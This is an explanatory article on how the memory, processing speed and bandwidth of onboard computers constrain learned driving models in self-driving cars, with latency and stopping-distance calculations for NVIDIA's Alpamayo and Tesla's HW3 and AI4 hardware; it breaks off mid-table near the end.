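# Onboard compute limits in self-driving vehicles: how memory and processing capacity constrain the safety of learned driving models

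## What the computer in a self-driving car has to do

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself for some or all of a journey. Its software uses data from cameras, and in many designs also radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), to work out where the car should go next. The software runs on an onboard computer, usually one or two main chips with their own memory, which the manufacturer installs when it builds the car. Increasingly, the central part of this software is a learned driving model, a neural network trained on driving data to turn sensor input into a planned path or control commands.

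The onboard computer's memory and processing speed limit which driving models a car can run. A network that needs more memory than the computer has will not load, and one that needs too much calculation will produce its decisions late.

### From camera image to steering command

Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian crossing. In a modular system, the older design, separate programs handle separate stages. One program maps the lanes, another detects objects in the images, including the pedestrian, a third predicts where the pedestrian will walk, and a fourth plans a path for the car. A controller then converts the path into a steering angle and a throttle or brake setting, and the cycle repeats with newer images. This design lets engineers build and test each stage separately. But according to the survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*,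 the hand-written rules and interfaces between stages often fail in unusual situations, and early errors carry through to later stages. For example, if the detector misses the pedestrian, the planner will choose a path without accounting for them.

A single learned model replaces most of this chain. It typically receives images from six to eight cameras, along with the car's speed and steering angle. Some models output a series of waypoints, which are positions the car should reach at set times in the next few seconds, and a controller converts these into steering, throttle and brake values. Others output those values directly.

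The newest type is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, a driving model built on a language model. It takes in video, may write out its reasoning, and outputs a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by the chip company NVIDIA, includes timings for each stage of one cycle:

- An encoder turns the camera images into tokens, the small units that a language model works on (3.4 milliseconds).
- The model reads in those tokens together with the route (16.5 milliseconds).
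- It writes about 40 tokens of explanation, for instance that the car is slowing for a stop sign (70 milliseconds).
- A separate component generates 64 waypoints, a tenth of a second apart (8.8 milliseconds).

The full cycle takes 99 milliseconds, just under the 100 milliseconds that the paper treats as the usual limit for real-time driving. Without the written explanation, it takes 29 milliseconds. These timings come from a workstation graphics card, not a chip made for cars. The paper covers models of several sizes, and its timing breakdown does not identify which one was used.

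### Why the work happens in the car

The driving model normally runs on board because running it in a data centre would require a fast, uninterrupted mobile connection. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (Parsa, Han and Choi, 2026) modelled the data-centre arrangement for New York City. Six high-definition cameras, a lidar and a radar produce 50 to 200 megabits of compressed data a second, while a 5G user can typically upload 10 to 50. Cars on the same street share the capacity of the same cell, and the answer has to be back within about 100 milliseconds. A car in a tunnel may have no connection at all and must still steer. Sending part of the work to a data centre is a more serious option than sending all of it.

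Training happens in data centres, before the car ever uses the model, and it can take as long as the developer is willing to pay for. In *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2026) distinguish the computation for training, which is done once, from the computation for running the model, which recurs with every frame. A method that requires more computation during training but less when the model runs can therefore be worthwhile for a car.

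### Supervised and unsupervised driving

The harm from a late or wrong decision depends on whether a person is ready to correct it. The usual scale for this has six levels, defined in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which the engineering body SAE International publishes jointly with the international standards organisation ISO. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), summarises the levels on one page in *Levels of Automation*, and the table follows its wording closely.

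| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives and watches |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Drives and watches |
| 2 | Partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Drives and watches |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Drives | Takes over when asked |
| 4 | High automation | Drives within limited areas | Rides |
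| 5 | Full automation | Drives on all roads, in all conditions | Rides |

Supervised driving means Levels 1 and 2, where a person must watch the road and take over when necessary. Unsupervised driving means Levels 4 and 5, where the car is responsible and no one has to watch. Level 3 falls between them because the person may stop watching but must remain available to take over. A level describes the feature that is switched on, so one car can offer features at several levels.

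Levels 3 and 4 differ in the fallback, which is what must happen when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle. A person provides the fallback at Level 3, while a Level 4 system must provide its own by bringing the car to what the standard calls a minimal risk condition, in practice a reasonably safe stop.

How safe the stop has to be is debatable. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objects that the standard lets the required stop vary with the type of failure in the driving system itself, so a system that could only ever halt in its own lane would pass as Level 4. It proposes a stricter test, under which the system fails if it doesn't reach the shoulder when the road and the rest of the car would allow it to stop there. Under that test, an onboard computer that loses too much capacity to find the shoulder has failed, even if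 the car stops without hitting anything.

Removing the driver therefore changes what the onboard computer has to do, and a computer that has proved adequate with a driver watching may not be adequate without one. When a supervised car reacts half a second late to a braking lorry, the driver is supposed to brake, though drivers do this imperfectly. An unsupervised car has no driver to make up for the delay. Its computer also needs enough spare capacity to stop the car safely when part of the computer fails.

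Most private cars still need a driver to supervise them, and NHTSA tells consumers that every vehicle for sale in the United States requires the driver's full attention. The Cybercab, a Tesla two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, is an exception. Tesla began offering it to a limited group of buyers in November 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026). Tesla aims to introduce unsupervised driving in its customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only inside the zones where its driverless taxis operate, as Lambert reported in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026).

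### Measuring the model and the computer

A driving model's *parameters* are the numbers set during training, and the model's size is how many it has. A common format uses two bytes for each parameter, so a model with ten billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes. *Inference* means running the trained model on new input. A car that runs its model ten times a second does so 36,000 times in an hour's drive.

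Two measures describe the computer's speed. *Latency* is the time from a sensor reading to the decision based on it. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 2.8 metres during a latency of 100 milliseconds. *Frame rate* is the number of images, or of decisions, that the computer processes each second. Car cameras commonly record 30 images a second, but the planning software may make only ten decisions in that time.

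Latency is the time from capturing an image to making a decision based on it, while frame rate is the number of decisions per second. A computer that starts on new images before finishing earlier ones can make ten decisions a second even though each is based on an image 300 milliseconds old. If it finishes each decision before starting the next, shorter latency raises the frame rate. For example, *FlashDrive* (2026) describes a VLA model with ten billion parameters that took 717 milliseconds per decision on a workstation graphics card, or about 1.4 decisions a second. Software shortcuts raised the rate to 6.6.

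The remaining terms describe the computer. *Memory capacity* is the number of gigabytes it can hold at once. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a fact sheet on the Alpamayo models, lists 64 gigabytes for DRIVE AGX Thor, the company's computer for cars; an ordinary laptop has perhaps 16. *Memory bandwidth* is the number of gigabytes per second that can move between the memory and the processor. Reading a 20-gigabyte model ten times a second requires a bandwidth of 200 gigabytes per second. *TOPS*, or trillions of operations per second, is the figure usually quoted for a chip's processing capacity.

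A chip with a high TOPS figure can still run a model slowly, because fetching data from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to fetch practically all the parameters from memory again. Suppose a chip with 1,000 TOPS and a memory bandwidth of 1,000 gigabytes a second runs a model with ten billion parameters. Each token requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 20 billion operations, which the chip could finish in 0.02 milliseconds. Fetching the 20 gigabytes of parameters takes 20 milliseconds, a thousand times as long, so doubling the chip's TOPS would barely speed up the model.

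*Alpamayo-R1* reports the same pattern on real hardware, where generating 40 tokens took four times as long as reading all the image tokens. Parsa and colleagues estimate that the token-by-token part of a VLA model would take about 114 milliseconds on 2025 data-centre hardware, which is more than the whole 100-millisecond allowance. They also attribute the delay to memory bandwidth. TOPS matters more in stages that process many tokens together, such as reading the image tokens.

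A chip's advertised speed also depends on how many bits each number has. NVIDIA quotes a peak of 2,000 trillion operations a second for Thor using four-bit numbers. A model that needs eight or 16 bits per number gets only a fraction of that speed.

### How driving models grew

Steering with a neural network goes back to ALVINN, a research system of the late 1980s, but the networks stayed small for decades. In 2016 Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained one to turn the pixels of a single front camera directly into steering commands, and ran it on an in-car computer. Their network, PilotNet, had 250,000 parameters according to *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019), or half a megabyte at two bytes each. By 2023 a research model called UniAD combined detection, prediction and planning for the whole scene around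 the car, which Parsa and colleagues estimate takes a few trillion operations per run. VLA models then added a language model, in the hope that its broad knowledge of the world would help in rare situations, and Parsa and colleagues estimate that these take about 60 trillion operations per run. Alpamayo 1.5, which NVIDIA (2026) released in March, has 10.5 billion parameters, about 42,000 times as many as PilotNet.

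Driving models have grown, but the largest ones show what developers would like a car to draw on, and the model on board may be a good deal smaller. NVIDIA followed Alpamayo 1.5 with a version of 34 billion parameters, and its fact sheet describes the whole family as teacher models that run in data centres. Developers are meant to use them for distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, and then put the small model in the car. NVIDIA expects the first production cars with such distilled models around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

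### Four budgets, fixed on the day of manufacture

An onboard model of any size has to work within limits on time, memory, power and heat, and money. A decision is useful only while the scene still matches the images it was based on. The model shares memory with the rest of the car's driving software. Every watt the computer draws comes from the car's own energy supply and turns into heat that the cooling system has to remove. Parsa and colleagues estimate that the onboard hardware for a VLA model costs up to $8,500 per vehicle per year, and it sits idle during the roughly 95% of the day when a private car is parked.

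A car's computer may have too little memory to run a driving model, however well the model drives. *Efficient Block-Layer Parallel Inference for Vision-Language-Action on Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes an attempt to run Orion, a VLA model, in a real vehicle alongside Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. Orion could not run because the graphics processor had too little memory left. It ran only after the researchers moved part of the work to the general-purpose processor, which cut the estimated peak demand on the graphics processor's memory from 45 gigabytes to 29. According to the paper, memory was short because manufacturers had sized the computers in existing vehicles for modular software.

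Any carmaker can end up with onboard computers that fall short of what newer driving models need, because cars last much longer than chips stay current. A car commonly stays on the road for well over ten years, while a new generation of chips arrives every few years. Tesla, for example, introduced its HW3 onboard computer in 2019 and the successor, AI4, in 2023. Driving models change even faster, and Alpamayo went through three generations in eight months. An owner can download new software overnight, but the car keeps the memory and processor it was built with. HW3 is the best-known computer to fall short in this way. When shareholders asked about upgrades for it in October 2026, Tesla skipped the question on its earnings call (Lambert, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, 2026).

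## How quickly the car must decide

An onboard computer is fast enough if the car can still avoid a hazard after waiting for the computer's decision. The time available depends on the car's speed, its brakes and how far away the hazard is when it comes into view.

### Turning stopping distance into a time limit

A car that has to stop travels at full speed while its computer reacts, and then slows under braking. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, add the two distances:

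stopping distance = (speed × reaction time) + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A car travelling at 29 metres per second (65 mph) and braking firmly at 7 metres per second squared covers 60 metres between applying the brakes and stopping. Every 100 milliseconds of latency adds 2.9 metres. The table includes two latencies from *FlashDrive* for the Alpamayo 1.5 model, 717 milliseconds as released and 151 milliseconds after the software shortcuts. The last column is calculated for a stopped lorry exactly 60 metres ahead, where a car with no latency would just stop in time.

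| Latency | Extra distance at 65 mph | Speed on hitting the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 2.9 m | 14 mph |
| 151 ms | 4.4 m | 18 mph |
| 717 ms | 20.8 m | 38 mph |

A delay of 100 milliseconds lengthens the stopping distance by only 5%, yet the car hits the lorry at 14 mph, because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. In town, latency accounts for a larger share of the stopping distance. At 10 metres per second (22 mph), the braking distance is 7 metres, so a latency of 717 milliseconds would double the stopping distance.

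Rearranged, the formula gives the time limit as the distance to the hazard minus the braking distance, all divided by the speed. This limit depends heavily on the viewing distance and the braking rate, so a figure in milliseconds means little unless both are stated. If the lorry comes into view at 80 metres, the car has 0.69 seconds to react. At 70 metres it has 0.34 seconds, and at 60 metres no computer is fast enough. With gentler braking of 4.9 metres per second squared, the car needs 86 metres to stop, so even an instant decision at 80 metres would come too late.

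### What the time limit has to cover

The model's running time is only part of the reaction time, so an engineer can use it to rule a model out but needs the full delay to show that the model is fast enough. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test on a real vehicle with a deadline of 1.2 seconds. The driving model, DriveVA, ran within the deadline, taking a median of 1.03 seconds. But other software first took 0.12 seconds to adjust and compress the camera image and hand it over, and decoding the result and passing the plan to the controller took another 0.34 seconds. Every plan missed the deadline, taking at least 1.40 seconds in total. At motorway speed, the car would travel 13 metres during the 0.46 seconds spent outside the model.

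The car's machinery adds its own delay. In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose AI models drove a real Toyota Corolla by sending it commands. The steering took a median of 1.9 seconds to complete 90% of a change in angle when the car was rolling, and 4.0 seconds from a standstill. The models' median time before a motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra to 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. Even with Astra, the car had typically driven about 4 metres since the camera took the last image the model had received.

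Frame rate matters too, because a hazard can appear just after the camera has taken an image. Suppose a model takes 717 milliseconds to make each decision and finishes one before starting the next. If a pedestrian steps out immediately after one image, it could take up to 717 milliseconds for the model to start on a new image and another 717 to reach a decision. In the worst case, the total delay is 1.43 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels 42 metres. If the computer could start a new decision every 100 milliseconds, with each still taking 717 milliseconds, the worst-case delay would fall to 0.82 seconds.

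A higher frame rate also gives the software more chances to detect something. Zhang, Chong and Youcef-Toumi (2023), in *How Does Perception Affect Safety*, calculated the effect for robots working beside people. If the software detects a person in a fraction *p* of frames and has time to process *m* frames before a collision, the probability that it misses the person every time is (1 − *p*)^*m*. With a detection rate of 80%, that probability is 0.8% after three frames and 0.006% after six. The formula assumes that frames are independent, which is optimistic for a car. If a detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes once, it is likely to miss them again a thirtieth of a second later.

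The time limit has to hold for the slowest frames as well as the average one. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* that the research model UniAD tends to take longer to decide when an obstacle appears. When one of its modules predicts that something may block the road, UniAD runs an extra collision-avoidance calculation that takes more than 150 milliseconds. Removing that module raised UniAD's driving score in simulation by 17%, even though the model then had less information about the road ahead. An average over a whole drive would hide these slow frames, since most of the drive contains no obstacle.

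### Zhuyi: calculating the lowest safe frame rate

How many frames a second a car needs is a separate calculation, because the software may need several frames before it trusts what it has detected. Hsiao, Hari and colleagues (2022), in *Zhuyi*, a paper from NVIDIA and Harvard University, set out a way to do it. Their model, also called Zhuyi, takes the positions and speeds of the vehicles around the car and works backwards to the longest latency that still avoids a collision. For each nearby vehicle it proceeds as follows:

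1. Start with a trial latency of one second.
2. Calculate the reaction time. This is the trial latency plus the time needed to confirm that the object is real, which Zhuyi sets at five times the difference between the trial latency and the system's current latency.
3. Calculate how far the car travels during the reaction time, and then under hard braking of at least 4.9 metres per second squared.
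4. Look for a future moment that meets two constraints. The distance the car has travelled must be no more than 90% of the distance to the other vehicle's position at that moment. The car's speed must also be no more than 90% of the other vehicle's, so that the car is no longer closing in.
5. If no such moment turns up, shorten the trial latency by 33 milliseconds and try again. The first latency that passes is the longest tolerable one.

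Each camera's latency limit is then the shortest tolerable latency among the vehicles in its view. Dividing one second by that limit gives the camera's minimum frame rate. For example, a front camera with a limit of 167 milliseconds needs six frames a second, while a side camera with a limit of 500 milliseconds needs two.

Confirming an object can take up most of the car's reaction time. Take a system that currently processes 30 frames a second, or one every 33 milliseconds. For a trial latency of 167 milliseconds, the confirmation time is five times 134 milliseconds, and the total reaction time is about 0.83 seconds. At 40 mph the car covers 15 metres in that time. So a result of six frames a second allows the car about 0.83 seconds to react, rather than a sixth of a second. Software that needed fewer frames to confirm an object could manage with a lower rate.

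Hsiao and colleagues tested Zhuyi with NVIDIA's driving software in nine simulated scenarios. They ran each scenario ten times at each of several frame rates to find the lowest rate at which the car avoided collisions. In a cut-out scenario, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stationary obstacle. In a cut-in scenario, another vehicle moves into the lane in front of the car.

| Scenario | Car's speed | Lowest safe rate in the simulator (frames a second) | Processing needed, by Zhuyi's estimate |
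|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-out | 20 mph | 2 | 12% |
| Fast cut-out | 40 mph | 6 | 36% |
| Cut-in | 70 mph | below 1 | 12% |
| Close cut-in | 60 mph | 3 | 10% |
| Close cut-in on a curve | 40 mph | 3 | 12% |
| Following a vehicle that brakes to a stop | 70 mph | below 1 | 36% |
| Vehicles to the front and side, first version | 40 mph | below 1 | 3% |
| Vehicles to the front and side, second version | 40 mph | below 1 | 8% |
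| Vehicles to the front and side, third version | 60 mph | below 1 | 11% |

The percentages compare Zhuyi's estimates with a system that processes 30 frames a second from each of three cameras, or 90 in total. At the most demanding moments, the estimates for the three cameras totaled 32 frames a second, or 36%. Zhuyi's estimates were higher than the lowest safe rate in every scenario, which left a safety margin.

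The frame rate the car needed varied sharply with the scene. Doubling the car's speed in the cut-out tripled the required rate. Yet a car following another at 70 mph needed only one frame a second, because it had 50 metres to spare. In a separate calculation, five frames a second were enough at any motorway speed when the car had 100 metres to avoid a collision. With only 30 metres, some combinations of speeds required more than 30 frames a second, and for many others no frame rate would have prevented a crash. A very high frame rate prevented a crash in only a narrow range of cases.

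These results are weaker evidence about ordinary roads. All nine scenarios take place on a three-lane road, and none includes a pedestrian or a junction. The calculation starts from objects that have already been identified, and Hsiao and colleagues left hidden and undetected objects to future work. In the cut-out scenario, another vehicle hides an obstacle, but the estimates in the table used the simulator's true positions, which included the obstacle before any camera could have shown it. In practice, the savings would come from running the front camera at six frames a second and the side cameras at two, but the simulator ran every camera at the same rate.

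Still, in every scenario the simulated car avoided collisions at six frames a second or fewer, which suggests that frame rate may not be the main limit. How early the software detects a hazard and how long it takes to act may matter more. The per-camera savings suit a modular system better than a single learned model, which usually processes the images from all its cameras together.

### What happens to driving when decisions come late

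Simulators can test the effect of delay more directly. In a closed-loop test, the model's decisions move a simulated car, and the car's new position determines the next images. Most such tests leave latency out. CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, normally stops its clock while the model computes, so a model that takes two seconds is not penalized compared with one that takes 20 milliseconds. In a closed-loop test in *FlashDrive*, the collision rate fell from 0.19 to 0.15 after the speed-up. But the paper doesn't describe traffic moving while the model computed, so shorter latency may not explain the improvement.

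In two studies from 2026, the simulated traffic kept moving while the car was deciding. Weng and Yun tested a small network that drives from a single front camera, using two simulated towns and 12 runs per setting. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, tested a larger, six-camera system on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, and drove every route three times at each delay. In both studies, the car held its previous steering, throttle and brake settings until the new command took effect.

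| Delay | Weng and Yun: runs with a collision | Wang and colleagues: successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–25% | 372 of 660 |
| 100 ms | 0–25% | 344 of 660 |
| 150 ms | 58% (full-size images) | not tested |
| 200 ms | 83–100% | not tested |
| 500 ms | not tested | 110 of 660 |
| 1,000 ms | not tested | 6 of 660 |

Weng and Yun describe the jump in the collision rate at about 150 milliseconds as a cliff. With 12 runs per setting, a single collision changes the rate by eight percentage points, so the exact position of the jump is uncertain. But the rise from at most 25% to at least 83% is too large to be due to chance.

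Delay probably makes driving less safe mainly by disrupting steering. At town speeds, an extra 50 milliseconds adds only about half a metre to the stopping distance. But with full-size images, the car crossed lane markings about ten times per route at a delay of 100 milliseconds and 67 times at 150 milliseconds. When a correction arrives late, the car has already drifted further, so the correction no longer fits and the next one has to undo it, which can lead the driving model to lose control of the car.

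Some cars may be less sensitive to delay than these results suggest. If the model outputs a path, the controller can keep following it while the model computes the next one. Both studies instead held the wheel and pedals still during the delay, which is a harsher test. In both studies, a longer delay also meant fewer decisions per second, so the results don't separate the effect of latency from that of frame rate.

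In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran the same trained model in the CARLA simulator with fresh commands either ten or 20 times a second. At the higher rate, the car completed 94% of its routes on average instead of 82%, and ran 6.9 red lights per kilometre instead of 10.4. However, its score for avoiding infractions fell from 0.45 to 0.37, which the researchers attributed to the car covering more road and meeting more traffic. The new system also hit other vehicles far more often than an older one that repeated every other command, 11.2 times per kilometre against 3.2.

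Ji and colleagues found a smaller effect when they ran UniAD on Bench2Drive at fixed frame rates. Its driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions, rose from 32.9 at one frame a second to 39.5 at 20, and levelled off between 20 and 24. UniAD drives poorly at any frame rate, so its score had less room to fall than that of the system Wang and colleagues tested. When the simulation included each model's real computing time, VAD lost a quarter of its usual score, while TCP, a much lighter model, lost almost nothing. VAD drives faster than UniAD, and the researchers suggest that this makes it more sensitive to delay.

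All of this evidence comes from simulators, and much of it measures scores rather than crashes. It supports the general conclusion that delays of several hundred milliseconds do serious harm when the car can only hold its last command. It doesn't show how often a car with a given latency would crash on real roads.

### Where the 100-millisecond target comes from

Many papers, including *Alpamayo-R1* and the cloud-computing study by Parsa and colleagues, treat 100 milliseconds as the limit for real-time driving. The figure probably began as a planning rate. A planner that makes ten decisions a second, one at a time, has 100 milliseconds for each. Wang and colleagues, for example, chose an interval of 0.1 seconds between decisions and required the latency to be no longer than that interval. Their own system exceeded the limit by 10 milliseconds.

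The experiments make 100 milliseconds a sensible target for driving in town, but they don't establish it as the boundary between safe and unsafe driving. Wang and colleagues conclude from their delay test that driving requires a latency of about 100 milliseconds, but they tested nothing between 100 and 500, so their results would fit a limit of 200 or 300 equally well. The sharp drop that Weng and Yun found is better evidence, though it comes from one small network. Suraksha, an earlier study cited by Hsiao and colleagues, found ten frames a second sufficient for a car with one camera, but only in the scenarios it examined. Li and colleagues' car, however, still benefited from more than ten commands a second.

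Stopping distance does not support a single figure either. In the earlier example of a lorry on the motorway, a car that could see 80 metres ahead had 690 milliseconds to react. If it could see only 62 metres, it would have 67 milliseconds, and a system that takes 100 milliseconds would be too slow.

Some engineers apply the target to the time the model takes to run, and others to the whole delay from camera to controller. In the vehicle described in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, the steps before and after the model took 460 milliseconds, so replacing the model with one that ran in 100 milliseconds would still have left a total delay of 560 milliseconds.

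### Changing the amount of work to meet the deadline

The time available to decide varies from scene to scene, so a computer can vary how much work it does. An early example is D3, a system that Gog, Kalra and colleagues at Berkeley published in 2022. According to Weng and Yun, D3 set deadlines based on the driving situation and switched between perception models of different speeds to meet them, which reduced collisions. However, it had to keep several models in memory at once, and a car's computer may not have room for them.

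Weng and Yun instead trained a single network to accept images of two sizes. Smaller images take less time to process, but a distant traffic light may shrink to a few pixels. Using only small images, with a latency of 50 milliseconds, the car ran 42 red lights in 12 drives and collided in two of them. Using only full-size images, at 100 milliseconds, it ran 14 red lights and collided in one drive. A version that switched to full-size images within five metres of a traffic light ran 15 and had no collisions. The simulator supplied the lights' locations, which a real car would have to get from a map.

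A computer may also have less capacity at some moments because other programs are using it. In *SlackDrive*, Pei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adjust the model's workload to allow for this. They first measure how long the model takes, and how well it plans, with different amounts of image data. During the drive, their program compares each decision's actual time with the expected time, and tracks the running average and how much the times vary. Before the next decision, it chooses the amount of image data with the best planning score that should still let the model finish within the time limit. If no amount should, it chooses the fastest option.

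The researchers tested the adaptive method on recorded driving scenes, where a late answer scored zero. With a limit of 180 milliseconds and a changing load on the computer, the full model was always late and scored zero. The smallest fixed setting scored 63.0 out of 100, a medium one 81.1, and the adaptive method 83.3. The adaptive method's advantage over a well-chosen fixed setting was small at this limit, but grew to 4.8 points at 250 milliseconds. Always choosing the smallest setting would have been a poor way to guarantee speed, because it led to a collision in 1,052 scenes where the medium setting did not.

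The adaptive method did worse than a fixed setting when the load jumped at random, because recent timings were then a poor guide to the next one. UniAD's slow frames would be similarly hard to predict, since they depend on an obstacle appearing in the road. To guarantee a deadline in such cases, engineers have to time the slowest calculation the model can trigger and decide what the car will do if an answer still comes late. Hsiao and colleagues suggest running Zhuyi during the drive and raising an alarm when a camera's frame rate falls below the minimum. Each run should take less than two milliseconds. The car could then start a backup system, switch off non-essential programs such as entertainment, or move processing from a quiet camera to a busy one. In their experiments, the researchers calculated the rates the car would need but did not test any of these responses.

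## Calculating whether a model fits the computer

An engineer can rule out many driving models before installing them by comparing each model's size with the computer's memory, the amount of arithmetic it does with the processor's speed, and the data it has to read with the memory's bandwidth. Each comparison assumes the best case, so a model that fails any of them can't run on that computer in time without changes. The engineer still has to test a model that passes all three on the real hardware.

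The example here is a hypothetical model with ten billion parameters running on Tesla's HW3 and AI4 computers. For each decision, it processes 3,000 tokens of images and text, then generates 16 tokens of reasoning, much as NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 does. Tesla does not publish the sizes of its driving models, which may be far smaller.

### Memory capacity

The computer has to hold the model's parameters and the data it produces while running:

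memory needed = (parameters × bytes per parameter) + working memory

The example model's parameters need 20 gigabytes if stored with 16 bits (two bytes) each, or 5 gigabytes with four bits each. Working memory holds intermediate results, including a cache of results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token.

*OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Roh, Kim and Kim, 2026) lists the memory used by each part of Alpamayo-R1-10B, an earlier version of Alpamayo 1.5. The model's 11.1 billion parameters take up 22.2 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The language part accounts for 16.5 gigabytes, the component that generates the path for 4.6, and the image encoder for 1.2. Working memory adds only about 1.5 gigabytes.

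Working memory grows when the model does more for each decision. According to *FlashDrive*, Alpamayo 1.5 needs 31.6 gigabytes at 16 bits to generate six candidate paths, about 10 gigabytes more than its parameters take up. Storing the language part's parameters at four bits reduced the total to 18.3 gigabytes. The reduction was much less than fourfold because the path component stayed at 16 bits and the working memory did not shrink in proportion. A "four-bit model" can therefore need much more memory than its parameter count suggests.

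Each of Tesla's computers has two main chips. TechInsights' teardown *Tesla FSD HW3.0* lists eight 2-gigabyte memory chips on the HW3 board, and the car-technology site 42HOW gives the same number. That makes 16 gigabytes in total, or 8 per main chip if they share it equally. AI4 has 16 gigabytes per main chip, according to *Tesla admits HW3 isn't enough for FSD, will set up micro factories* (Ro, 2026).

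The calculation should use the figure for a single chip. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla's New HW3 Self-Driving Computer* (2019), HW3 has two chips so that they can check each other and one can keep running if the other fails. Each chip must hold the whole model for this to work. Splitting a large model across both would double the available memory but remove the backup.

| Example model | Memory needed | One AI4 chip (16 GB) | One HW3 chip (8 GB) |
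|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 21.5 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| 4 bits | 6.5 GB | Fits, with 9.5 GB left | Fits, with 1.5 GB left |

The remaining memory has to hold the operating system, the camera images and the rest of the driving software, so the four-bit model would be a tight fit on HW3. The 18.3-gigabyte version of Alpamayo 1.5 would not fit on one AI4 chip.

Some systems can run a model that is too big for their memory, but only extremely slowly. Roh and colleagues tried Alpamayo-R1-10B on a consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, the same amount as an AI4 chip. Under Linux, the program stopped with an error. Under Windows, the graphics driver moved data between the card and the computer's main memory, and a single decision took 70 seconds. They estimate that the same card would take 2.9 seconds if it had enough memory.

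### Processing

The second calculation gives the time the processor needs for the arithmetic:

processing time = operations per decision ÷ usable operations per second

A model with ten billion parameters needs 60 trillion operations to process 3,000 tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token. This matches the estimate by Parsa and colleagues for a VLA model. The 16 tokens of reasoning add less than 1% to the total.

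"Usable" matters because no program keeps every arithmetic unit busy all the time. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) assumes that a robot model can use 40% of the peak speed of Orin, the NVIDIA chip that came before Thor, and calls this assumption relatively optimistic. It reduces Orin's 43 trillion 16-bit operations a second to about 17 trillion, and the example model would then need 3.5 seconds to take in its images.

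In *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion*, Patel and Kostovic (2023) calculated AI4's peak from the chip's design. Each chip has three neural-network processors, each with 9,216 units that can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. At 2.2 billion cycles a second, that comes to about 122 trillion operations a second. The example model's 60 trillion operations would take 0.49 seconds at this peak and 1.2 seconds at 40% of it. HW3 has less processing capacity and would take longer.

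Storing the parameters with four bits does not reduce the number of operations. It speeds up the arithmetic only if the chip has circuits that multiply four-bit numbers directly. Otherwise the chip must convert them to a longer format before multiplying.

### Memory bandwidth

The third calculation gives the time needed to fetch the parameters:

time per step = bytes read per step ÷ bandwidth

The model processes all the image tokens together in one step, or pass through the model, and needs another step for each token it writes. According to Patel and Kostovic, each AI4 chip has a memory bandwidth of 224 gigabytes a second. Reading the model's 5 gigabytes takes 22 milliseconds, so writing 16 tokens takes at least 0.36 seconds. At 16 bits, each token would take 89 milliseconds even if the model fitted in memory.

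### How much bandwidth HW3 really has

Published figures for HW3's memory bandwidth range from 28 to 68 gigabytes a second. Tesla gave the highest figure in 2019, as the bandwidth of each chip. By that figure, AI4 has 3.3 times the bandwidth of HW3.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave a different account at the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), Musk said that HW3's effective bandwidth, the rate at which data actually reaches the processor, is about an eighth of AI4's. Tesla had intended it to be a third. Musk likened the problem to a hardware defect and blamed circuitry in the chip's network controller that came from another company, which he did not name. The controller probably carries data between the memory and the processing units.

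Musk gave a ratio of one eighth, and journalists calculated the bandwidth from it. An eighth of AI4's 224 gigabytes a second is 28, about 40% of the original figure. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) attributes this calculation to the electric-car news site Electrek. A rival figure of 48 gigabytes a second is an eighth of about 384, the AI4 bandwidth that Electrek (2026) had reported in April.

The figure of 28 gigabytes a second fits the other evidence better. AI4's 224 is about three times HW3's advertised 68, which is the increase Musk said Tesla intended, while 384 would be nearly six times as much. The memory that Patel and Kostovic describe also gives 224, because it has 128 data lines carrying 14 gigabits a second each. The 384 may be a total for both AI4 chips, since Electrek listed it with AI4's total memory of 32 gigabytes when comparing AI4 with other computers. If so, each AI4 chip would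 have 192, and an eighth of that would be 24 gigabytes a second for each HW3 chip, which is close to 28.

There were earlier signs of a problem. Tesla increased the bandwidth so much in AI4 that Patel and Kostovic suspected in 2023 that HW3 had struggled to keep its processor busy. Electrek (2026) quoted Musk in July as saying that HW3 had an eighth of AI4's bandwidth. That ratio did not match Tesla's specifications until Musk described the fault. The best available estimate is around 28, but all these figures come from specifications or Musk's remarks, not from a published test of the chip.

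The next table shows how long the four-bit example model would take at each bandwidth. The last column shows how far a car travels at 65 mph while the model generates its 16 tokens.

| Computer and bandwidth | One pass | 16 tokens | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4, 224 GB a second | 22 ms | 0.36 s | 10 m |
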